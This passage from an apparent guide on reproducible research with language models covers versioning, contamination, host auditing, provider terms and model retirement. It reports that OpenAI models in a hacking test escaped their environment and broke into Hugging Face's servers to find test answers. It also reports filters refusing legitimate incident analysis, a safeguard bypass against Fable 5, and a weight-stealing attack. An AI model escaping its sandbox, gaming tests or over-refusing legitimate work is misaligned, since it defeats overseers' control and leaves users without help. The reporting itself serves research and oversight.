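### Versioning, credit assignment and missing information

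When a provider changes the model behind a name, earlier results are no longer evidence about the model that name refers to. Michaelov and colleagues think a provider could solve this versioning problem by letting customers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving trustworthy assurances about both. They knew of no provider that did all of this. Dated snapshots partly solve the problem, but customers have to trust the provider not to change them.

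Outsiders can't tell which part of a closed system produced its behaviour, which is known as the credit assignment problem. A system that can call a calculator does better at arithmetic than its language model would alone. Hidden prompts, filters, web search and the sampling method can also affect an answer.

Moonshot AI's own test results for Kimi K3 contain a recent example. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 35. *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, reports in a footnote that Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. In a fallback, a filter declines a request and another Claude model takes over. The score of 35 therefore measures Anthropic's service with its filters on, which is useful to a customer choosing a service but is weak evidence about which model programs better.

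Information restriction is a problem because many measurements need more than the text a model produces. For example, one test of whether a model has a basic grasp of physical objects describes a camper who forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would work and water would not, but neither is the most likely next word. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can check whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". If the researcher can see only text, they have to ask the model which word makes more sense, and the test then also measures how well the model answers questions. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that asking the model directly favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so it could make closed models look better than most open ones.

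Asking a model how confident it is does not solve the problem. The model generates the stated percentage as text, and that percentage may not match the probability the model computed for its answer.

Michaelov and colleagues combine the three problems into a guide to what each kind of model can support. The examples here are added:

| Claim | Example | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
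| Existence proof | "A model passed this exam" | Enough | Enough |
| Solutions that others can check | "This proof, which a model wrote, is correct" | Enough | Enough |
| Evaluation | "Model A answers 80% of these questions correctly" | Only if the researcher can deal with versioning | Enough |
| Comparison | "Model A is better than model B at this" | Only if the researcher can deal with versioning and credit assignment | Enough |
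| Explanation from behaviour | "Model A fails because it relies on word order" | Only if the researcher can deal with all three problems | Enough |
| Explanation from internal mechanisms | "These components of model A produce the error" | Not enough | Sometimes enough, but may also need training data or code |

### How far the argument holds

Closed models are easy to justify for the first two rows. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, and a single pass on an exam shows that a machine can pass it. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models as an upper baseline, a high score that shows readers how far an open model falls short.

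They make another exception for research on people and society. Someone who studies whether a popular chatbot gives dangerous advice should test that chatbot, because its users interact with its hidden prompts and filters as well as the model. Credit assignment is not a problem here, because the study is about the whole product. Versioning is still a problem, so the results hold only for the dates of the test.

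The argument is weaker where it treats repeatability and generality as nearly the same thing. Other researchers can rerun an experiment on downloaded weights, but the result may apply only to that model. If ten closed models from four companies all make the same mistake over two years, that finding probably generalises better than one from a single open model that makes the same mistake, even if nobody can rerun the ten tests. Studies that test both open and closed models gain some repeatability and some generality.

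Michaelov and colleagues also consider the objection that only closed models reach the highest performance. They reply that published scores for closed models have the same three problems, so a high score generally doesn't justify choosing a closed model. Researchers who study what the best AI can do still have to use closed models, and should phrase their results as existence proofs with a date.

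Michaelov and colleagues also slightly overstate what open weights allow. Their guide lists open weights as enough for evaluation, but they say elsewhere in the paper that an unknown overlap between training and test data can badly distort results. NVIDIA's page on Kimi K3, for example, lists the size, collection and labelling of the model's training data as undisclosed. Researchers can avoid the overlap by writing new questions after the weights are released, because the released weights are fixed and the model can't have been trained on those questions.

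To show what in the training caused a behaviour, researchers need a fully open model, and often its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. New questions do not help with this. The evidence is stronger if researchers can compare several training runs that differ only in their random starting point, because the comparison shows which behaviours arise by chance.

### What researchers do with weights

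Michaelov and colleagues reason about what researchers could establish, whereas Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) looked at what researchers had done. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, written at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), they read papers from 2019 to 2024 that named one of eight open model families, from GPT-2 to Llama-3, in the title or abstract. They found 258 that needed the weights, or 242 after removing duplicates. They then read a smaller set of papers on closed models, 137 of which had used one.

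Miller and colleagues sorted the work into eight uses:

| Need for weights | Use |
| --- | --- |
| Always | Continued pretraining, which extends a model's general knowledge |
| Always | Compression, which makes a model smaller or faster |
| Always | Combining models, or linking text with images |
| Always | Measuring how models and hardware perform together |
| Always | Modifying the model itself |
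| Mostly | Fine-tuning for a particular task or field |
| Mostly | Examining a model's internals |
| Never | Prompting, meaning any study of inputs and outputs |

Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt them. Some APIs offer fine-tuning or limited access to a model's internal values, but Miller and colleagues found these services generally too restricted for research.

The sample shows that researchers use weights in many different ways, but it can't show how often they need them. For open models, Miller and colleagues kept only papers that needed the weights, so they dropped every study that just prompted Llama. For the largest model families, they also started from the 100 most cited papers, which favours older and more influential work. Many people who choose open-weight models today probably only prompt them. They could do the same work through a closed API, and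 the main benefit of using open weights is that others can repeat their work.

### How a one-sided test misled readers about GPT-4

A 2023 dispute shows that a flaw in a test can look like a change in the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time. One task was to think step by step and say whether a number is prime.

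In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 numbers correctly in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. GPT-3.5 improved from 7.4% to 86.8%. Fortune (2023) gave the same percentages but wrongly said that the researchers had repeatedly asked about one number, 17,077. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost much of its ability.

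In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a program that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores zero, though neither does any mathematics. They therefore tested the four snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30, so the models couldn't use shortcuts such as checking the last digit.

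The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 switched the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that only the usual answer had changed between versions.

A balanced test, with as many composites as primes, exposes this kind of guessing:

accuracy = (share of primes correct + share of composites correct) / 2

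Suppose the March version also called 97.6% of the composites prime. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, its accuracy would be (97.6 + 2.4) / 2, or 50%. If the June version called 97.6% of the composites composite, its accuracy would be (2.4 + 97.6) / 2, also 50%, so the 95-point fall would disappear.

Chen and colleagues then revised their paper and added 500 composites of their own. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This result differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's largely because of the choice of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of these are even or end in 5, and only about 5% have no prime factor below 30.

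It helps to compare GPT-4 with a very simple rule: answer "composite" if the number is even or ends in 5, and "prime" otherwise.

| Test set | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Last-digit rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| 500 primes and 500 random composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | about 84% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites without small factors | near 50% | near 50% | 50% |

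The bottom row for GPT-4 follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that each snapshot nearly always gave the same answer. On the random composites, the March version did no better than the last-digit rule. It may not have used that rule, but a score of 84% is no evidence that it could test whether a number is prime. The June version called almost 99% of the numbers composite.

The snapshots did differ in whether they followed the instruction to think step by step. The June version did not, so GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap on the random set appeared only when the March version wrote out its steps.

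The two teams disagree about whether those steps were real reasoning. For 19,997, the March version's answer listed every prime that had to be tried and then stated that none of them divides the number, without showing any division. Chen and colleagues print this answer as an example of correct reasoning, while Narayanan and Kapoor use it as an example of pretending. The text alone can't settle this. To look for the divisions, researchers would have needed GPT-4's activations, which outsiders didn't have.

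The evidence supports the claim that GPT-4's behaviour on this prompt changed sharply within three months, which matters to anyone who had built software or a study around the old behaviour. But it does not show that GPT-4 became worse at mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar flaw in the programming test, which counted an answer as a failure if the model added explanatory text around its code, even if the code was right.

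They could check this because OpenAI still offered both snapshots and Chen and colleagues had published their data. Both GPT-3.5 snapshots are no longer available, as Michaelov and colleagues note, so nobody can test them on a better set of numbers.

### Test questions that leak through an API

A closed model can also appear to improve because it was trained on test questions. Researchers who test a closed model send the questions to its provider, and often the answers too, for example when the prompt includes solved examples. If the provider trains a later version on what users send, that version may have learned part of the test. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) discusses such leaks, and Michaelov and colleagues cite it on this risk.

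The effect on a score is easy to estimate. If a model would normally answer a share *a* of the questions correctly, and has memorised the answers to a share *f* of them, then

measured score = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*

With *a* = 60% and *f* = 20%, the measured score is 68%. A study that compared this version with an earlier one would report eight points of progress that came entirely from the leak.

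Downloaded weights do not change when prompted, so a private test run on the researcher's own machine stays private. Tests posted online can end up in the training data of both open-weight and API models, because developers collect that data from the web.

Before sending anything to a closed model, researchers should check what the terms allow the provider to do with prompts. They can also hold back part of the test until the final run. In a long project, they can write new questions of similar difficulty for each round. If a new version of the model does much better on the old questions than on the new ones, the old questions have probably leaked.

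### Checking that a hosted model matches the published weights

Many researchers avoid the hardware problem by paying a hosting company to run an open-weight model. The host may quantize the weights to save money, add a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made), or make a mistake in the software. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such changes that needs only the text of the model's answers.

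The researcher first runs the published weights on a trusted machine and collects several answers to each test prompt, then sends the same prompts to the host with the same settings. If the host runs the same model, the two sets of answers should differ only by chance.

To compare them, the test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character, and uses this count as their similarity. It then computes

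*D* = (average similarity of two reference answers) + (average similarity of two host answers) − 2 × (average similarity of a reference answer and a host answer)

Statisticians call *D* the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, "red" and "blue", and a pair of answers has a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference model picks each word half the time, while the host's model picks "red" 90% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5, two host answers with probability 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²), and one of each with probability 0.5. So *D* = 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the host's model also picked each word half the time, *D* would be zero.

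With a limited number of answers, *D* will rarely be exactly zero, even for identical models. To find out how large *D* gets by chance, the researcher can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recompute *D*, and repeat this many times. If the original *D* is larger than 99% of the recomputed values, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It almost always detected when one model had been replaced entirely by another, but it detected only about three-quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models.

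Gao and colleagues then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of no more than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, whether the team ran those weights at 32 or 16 bits. At the 1% significance level they used, chance alone would produce less than one such result on average. All of Perplexity's versions failed the test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

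A failed test shows a difference, which may or may not make the model worse. On programming problems, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine hosts, and all of Together's versions passed. The paper discloses this and states that the team shared nothing with any host before publication.

Newer tests are cheaper and can detect more. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and Qin describe IRIS, which prompts a model for random numbers or strings and uses the characteristic biases in its output to help identify it. IRIS can also estimate what share of requests a service passes to a cheaper model. When 30% of requests were diverted, it detected this with an average power of 85% for pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough. In a live audit, it found differences in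 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same model, which its developers attribute to quantization and low-level software. At that rate, researchers should expect two hosts to differ and ask whether the difference is large enough to affect their result.

Both methods need trusted reference answers, which are hard to get for a model as large as Kimi K3. *Forty Questions* (2026) also compares each host with the pooled answers of other hosts that offer the same model. Its audit covered 104 hosted versions of 14 models, took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20. This method can find a host whose answers differ from the others', but it would miss a change that most hosts have made.

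A higher price doesn't protect against these problems. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that a host's price did not predict its accuracy, although expensive hosts were faster. Several hosts did about equally well on easy tasks, but some fell far behind on harder reasoning. Hosts can also set different limits on input length, which matters for studies of long documents (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026).

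Researchers face a greater risk when they buy access to closed models from unofficial resellers, which may not supply the model they advertise. They often do so because the official API is expensive or unavailable in their country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They tested three popular ones. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed an identity check. The check is probabilistic and the team didn't test the other 14 services, but results from an undocumented reseller are poor evidence about the model named in the paper.

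Researchers who run the weights themselves no longer depend on a host, but their results still depend on the software they use. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points lower on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with the popular program Ollama than with the reference software. The choice of program rarely changed the ranking of models in that study because their scores were far apart, so it matters most when two models have similar scores.

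Default settings account for much of this variation. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) measured how much one model's score on one test varied between programs. With each program's default settings, the standard deviation was about 4.4 percentage points (a variance of 0.00190). The programs' inherent differences accounted for only 39% of that variance and would alone produce a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Sampling noise and differing defaults caused the rest, part of which researchers can remove at no cost by setting every option explicitly.

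### How much memory a model needs

Whether a research group can run a model itself depends mainly on memory. The weights need

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A byte is eight bits, so a parameter stored in 16 bits takes two bytes.

| Storage | Bytes per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB | 5,600 GB |
| 8-bit | 1 | 8 GB | 2,800 GB |
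| 4-bit | 0.5 | 4 GB | 1,400 GB |

Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) say in *LLMs in Qualitative Research* that the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model take up about 8 GB. That is correct for 8-bit storage, but at 16 bits they take up about 16 GB. Either version fits on a single good graphics card.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot trained it to work with 4-bit weights. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 1,400 GB. The published files take up 1,560 GB because the format also stores scaling factors and some parts of the model use more bits. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different ones.

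The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips as the minimum. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's deployment report, describes running the model on 16 older chips. The weights took up 102.75 GB on each chip, leaving about 38 GB for everything else.

Researchers often quantize a model to make it fit on their hardware, but this changes the model they are testing. If the developer published 16-bit weights, a 4-bit copy is an altered version, and a paper should describe it as one. This doesn't apply to K3's 4-bit weights, which are the original.

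For groups that lack suitable hardware but want to study internal states, Michaelov and colleagues suggest the Deep Inference Fabric facilities in the US and Europe, and NNsight, a software tool for inspecting and changing activations. For work that needs only probabilities and control over sampling, they suggest Hugging Face's paid hosting. These services support particular models, so it is best to check the current list before designing a study around one. A smaller model from the same family may also be enough. Most of the open models that Miller and colleagues examined had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which a single chip or a small group of chips can handle.

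### A procedure for a repeatable study

Michaelov and colleagues end with a checklist of questions about whether a paper makes claims that go beyond one run, whether others can obtain the identical system, and whether the researchers know enough about the model to support the claim. The checklist is most useful before the experiment, when the answers can still affect the choice of model. If others cannot obtain the identical system, the researchers can narrow the claim, add an open-weight model, or explain why only a closed product is suitable.

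The next step is to try the test on something that can't have the ability being tested. A rule that always gives the same answer would have revealed the flaw in the all-prime test within minutes, and the last-digit rule would have shown that the composites were too easy. Reporting results separately for each type of question, such as primes and composites, lets readers spot guessing.

What to fix and keep depends on how the researchers reach the model:

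| Access | Fix before the run | Record | Archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model through its official API | A dated snapshot if there is one; every available setting; fallbacks off | Time of each call; model named in each response; refusals and fallbacks | All prompts and raw responses |
| Open-weight model through a host | One named host, with automatic switching off; every setting | Host; stated precision; dates; result of an equality test | The same, plus the reference answers used in the test |
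| Downloaded weights | Exact version of the files; prompt template; precision; sampling settings | Download source and date; software versions; hardware | The same, plus the code and, if the licence allows, the weights |
| Fully open model | As for downloaded weights, plus the version of the training data | Any test questions found in the training data | As for downloaded weights, plus the code for that search |

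Salgado and colleagues warn that even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because small rounding differences on the provider's chips can change a word. Researchers should therefore run each prompt several times and report how much the answers vary.

For a closed model, Gao and colleagues' test can also detect changes during a study. Researchers send the same 25 prompts ten times each on the first day and again on the last, then compare the two sets of answers. If the sets clearly differ, they should not pool data from before and after the change. The test can miss small changes, so it is also wise to finish the main run within days and to alternate between competing models rather than finish testing one before starting the next.

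The saved responses will remain after the provider withdraws a closed model. Other researchers can't use them to test the model on new questions, but they can rescore the old answers, look for refusals that the original team counted as errors, or check whether every correct answer was "yes".

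## Checking what an API provider can forbid, change or withdraw

A study that runs on an API depends on the provider until its last experiment is finished, and so does any later attempt to repeat it. The provider can forbid a use, block single requests, limit their number, hide part of the output, exclude a country, keep its best model for chosen partners, retire a model or close an account. Providers do these things because some customers misuse models, competitors copy them, and old models cost money to keep running, but rules aimed at criminals and rivals often restrict researchers too.

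### Terms that forbid training a competing model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict what customers may do with a model's outputs. For people who train models, the most important restriction is on using outputs as training data. Anthropic allows customers to use Claude's outputs for tools that analyse sentiment, sort content, extract information or summarise text, but it forbids them to train competing models, such as general-purpose chatbots, or to help anyone else do so.

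Dunivin trained SciBERT on labels from DeepSeek. Claude's terms would seem to allow the same use of Claude's labels, because SciBERT only classifies text, but they would not allow fine-tuning a small Llama model on Claude's answers to make a general assistant.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of breaking this rule. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

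| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts were after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces a substitute for the chain of thought that the API hides. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and tips from other firms. It described this evidence without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

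Anthropic objects that distillation lets rivals acquire capabilities cheaply, produces copies that are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and weakens US limits on chip exports to China. The safeguards objection also applies to a university that publishes an open model, but the chip objection does not apply to a university in, say, Toronto.

Researchers' use of an API can also look like distillation. Anthropic lists heavy volume in a few areas and very repetitive prompts among the signs of an attack, and a benchmark run has both. The attacks averaged about 700 exchanges per account (16 million across 24,000 accounts), fewer than the 5,000 in an evaluation that puts 500 questions to a model ten times. Anthropic also looks for coordination between accounts, which should spare most academic users, though perhaps not a class of students who all run the same benchmark. Since the attacks, it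 has tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, because fraudsters often used them to get access.

One of Anthropic's countermeasures against distillation directly threatened evaluations, because it silently made Claude Fable 5's answers worse on requests flagged as possible distillation. Anthropic apologised in June 2026 and said such requests would instead visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator can count refusals and fallbacks, but cannot correct for worse answers that look like ordinary ones.

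The ban has so far had limited practical effect on academics who train open models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by a developer of the fully open Olmo models, describes the rule as largely unenforced. Olmo itself is partly distilled from closed models, and the author knew of only one prominent case before those involving the Chinese companies in which a provider had restricted corporate accounts. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology. The author prefers to call the Chinese companies' conduct jailbreaking or API abuse, because the term "distillation attack" could discredit a method that most of the field uses.

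An unenforced ban is still a risk for a research group, because the provider could start enforcing it after the group has published a dataset and a model. It is safer to generate training data with an open-weight model whose licence allows it. Nvidia did much the same with its latest Nemotron models, which Interconnects describes as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models.

The law restricts distillation less than providers' contracts do. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to reverse engineering because it studies a model's behaviour without copying its code or weights, so copyright claims are weak and the dispute is mainly about contract terms. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that Chinese universities and companies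 openly describe training on the outputs of US models. The article notes that this is not illegal.

That could change. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions against Chinese firms for covert, industrial-scale distillation. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a bill that would have NIST, the US standards agency, work on countermeasures. Interconnects raises the concern that broad rules would hurt Western academics and small companies most, because they rely on Chinese open-weight models that may be partly distilled.

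### Refusals in the middle of an emergency

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the log to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

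The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally have taken, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the team's systems.

The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, and had reduced their refusals for the test and left off the filters that customers face (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped the test environment and searched for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. They were therefore working without the filters that stopped the defenders. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme that allows vetted defenders more freedom, and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

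Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but says the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The episode shows that someone with an obviously legitimate purpose can be refused when there is no time to appeal. Because it is only one case, it doesn't show how often filters block legitimate security work.

Such refusals are partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

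For a study, refusals are missing data, and they are rarely missing at random. If a model gets *C* of *N* questions right and a filter blocks *R* of them, the score without the filter would lie somewhere between

*C* / *N* and (*C* + *R*) / *N*

Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 1,000 chemistry questions and the model answers 720 of the other 900 correctly. Leaving out the blocked questions gives 80%, but the model's accuracy on the full set could be anything from 72% to 82%. If a rival model with no filter scores 79%, the test can't show which model is more accurate, and readers can't see this if a paper reports only the 80%.

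### Limits on speed, settings and visible reasoning

Every provider caps how much a customer can send. The caps can tighten, as when Anthropic warned in its August 2025 *Release Notes* that some customers might run into rate-limit errors. They can also differ by model. When Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July 2026, many subscribers could use at most half their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to buy credits to use it.

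The time a study needs is easy to work out in advance:

minutes = number of calls / calls allowed per minute

A test with 1,000 prompts, 20 repetitions and three versions of the instructions takes 60,000 calls. That takes 20 hours at a rate limit of 50 calls a minute, but more than eight days at five a minute, which is long enough for the provider to change the model behind an undated name. Long prompts can slow the test further, because providers often cap tokens as well as calls.

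Providers also remove settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, top_p or top_k (which limits sampling to a fixed number of top-scoring tokens). Anthropic recommends steering the model with the prompt instead. A prompt may produce more varied slogans, but it can't reproduce an experiment that ran at a temperature of zero. Earlier API versions still accept the settings for models older than Claude 4.7, so researchers who need these settings have to keep using both an old API version and an old model.

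OpenAI is also withdrawing its self-service fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop existing customers from starting new jobs on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI shuts down their base model, which it will do for GPT-4o on 14 January. Betley and colleagues used this service for *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which GPT-4o began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on insecure code. Nobody will be able to repeat that experiment on GPT-4o through the standard service, although the team also reported the effect in open-weight models.

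AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026. Newer models provide the full reasoning only as an encrypted block, which the customer's program sends back unread with the next message so that the model can continue from it.

From Claude Fable 5.1 on, a block of encrypted reasoning works only in the conversation that produced it, and the API can reject a request if the customer has changed an earlier part of that conversation. Anthropic says this is meant to make distillation harder. But researchers also commonly rewrite earlier turns to find out what a model's answer depends on, for example by changing one fact in the second message and checking whether the fifth reply changes. They can probably still do this if they leave out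 the encrypted blocks, but then they are testing the model without its earlier reasoning.

The worry about theft is well founded for log-probabilities. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed that one layer of a closed model's weights can be recovered by combining log-probabilities with a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. They recovered that layer from two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. One layer of a small model has little commercial value, but the attack showed that outputs researchers need for measurement can also leak weights.

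### The 18 days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

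The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and most customers had Fable 5 back on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), reporting the end of the restrictions in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, added that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The recall was prompted by outside testing at Amazon, where researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall. It reported that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale and said the order gave no details of the government's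 concern. But others can test the claim about Kimi K2.7, since its weights are public.

The model also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8. A programming benchmark that began on 11 June and ended on 2 July would therefore have mixed results from two services under one name, even though Anthropic announced no change to the model itself.

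Researchers who had planned their summer around Fable 5 could have foreseen that access might depend on where they lived or which passport they held, even though they could not have predicted the order itself. Research groups often include people of several nationalities, and an order that a provider *could* enforce person by person would leave only some members of such a group able to run the experiment.

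Fable 5 customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A team that works with patient interviews can't use the model if it has promised its ethics board that no outside company will store them.

Providers can restrict access to their strongest capabilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It gave the model only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and after the June order it restored access first to US organisations that the government had approved. Everyone else can study the underlying model only through Fable 5's filters. Because their results describe the filtered service, they can't tell how dangerous the model would be if the filters failed, which is often what safety researchers want to know.

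### What happens when a model retires

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its model for writing code, that it would close access that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science papers with Codex in the abstract, not including work published elsewhere or still in progress. OpenAI suggested replacing Codex with GPT-3.5, which did worse on some tasks. If a result can't be reproduced on a different model, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ.

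After complaints, OpenAI promised to keep Codex available to researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported that the company had not realised how much people liked the model. Researchers had to apply through a form, OpenAI decided who qualified, and access would last for "a limited period of time", with no end date given. This rescued some ongoing projects but did little for the published papers, because someone who doubts a result in 2026 needs access to the model then.

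Notice periods are longer now, and both large providers publish them:

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
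| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw models on shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Codex was still in beta when OpenAI shut it down, so under today's rules OpenAI might well treat such a model as a preview and give as little as two weeks' notice.

OpenAI has not always given its minimum of six months' notice before shutting down a model. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. It gave no safety or compliance reason, and a customer complained about the lack of notice on OpenAI's community forum. Trišović and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to classify citations, so anyone checking their 78% figure after the shutdown will need a different classifier.

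Anthropic gives shorter notice but announces a minimum availability period for each model in advance, usually a year from release. Its models don't usually last much longer than that: Claude Opus 4.1 was available for exactly a year, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months. A study that takes six months to run and nine months to pass peer review will often be published after the model it tested is no longer available.

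Providers retire models mainly because of cost. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. The company acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparison, has committed to preserving the weights, and hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point. Its one exception so far is Claude Opus 3, which was retired in January 2026 but is still available to paying users of Claude's app, and researchers can request API access to it. Some OpenAI customers can arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown through the sales department, but this is unlikely to fit a university budget.

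### Safe harbour for people who test safeguards

A provider can close a user's account as well as withdraw a model. People who test safeguards are particularly at risk because they have to attempt things that the terms forbid. In late 2023, the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him, then banned the new accounts he opened to continue testing.

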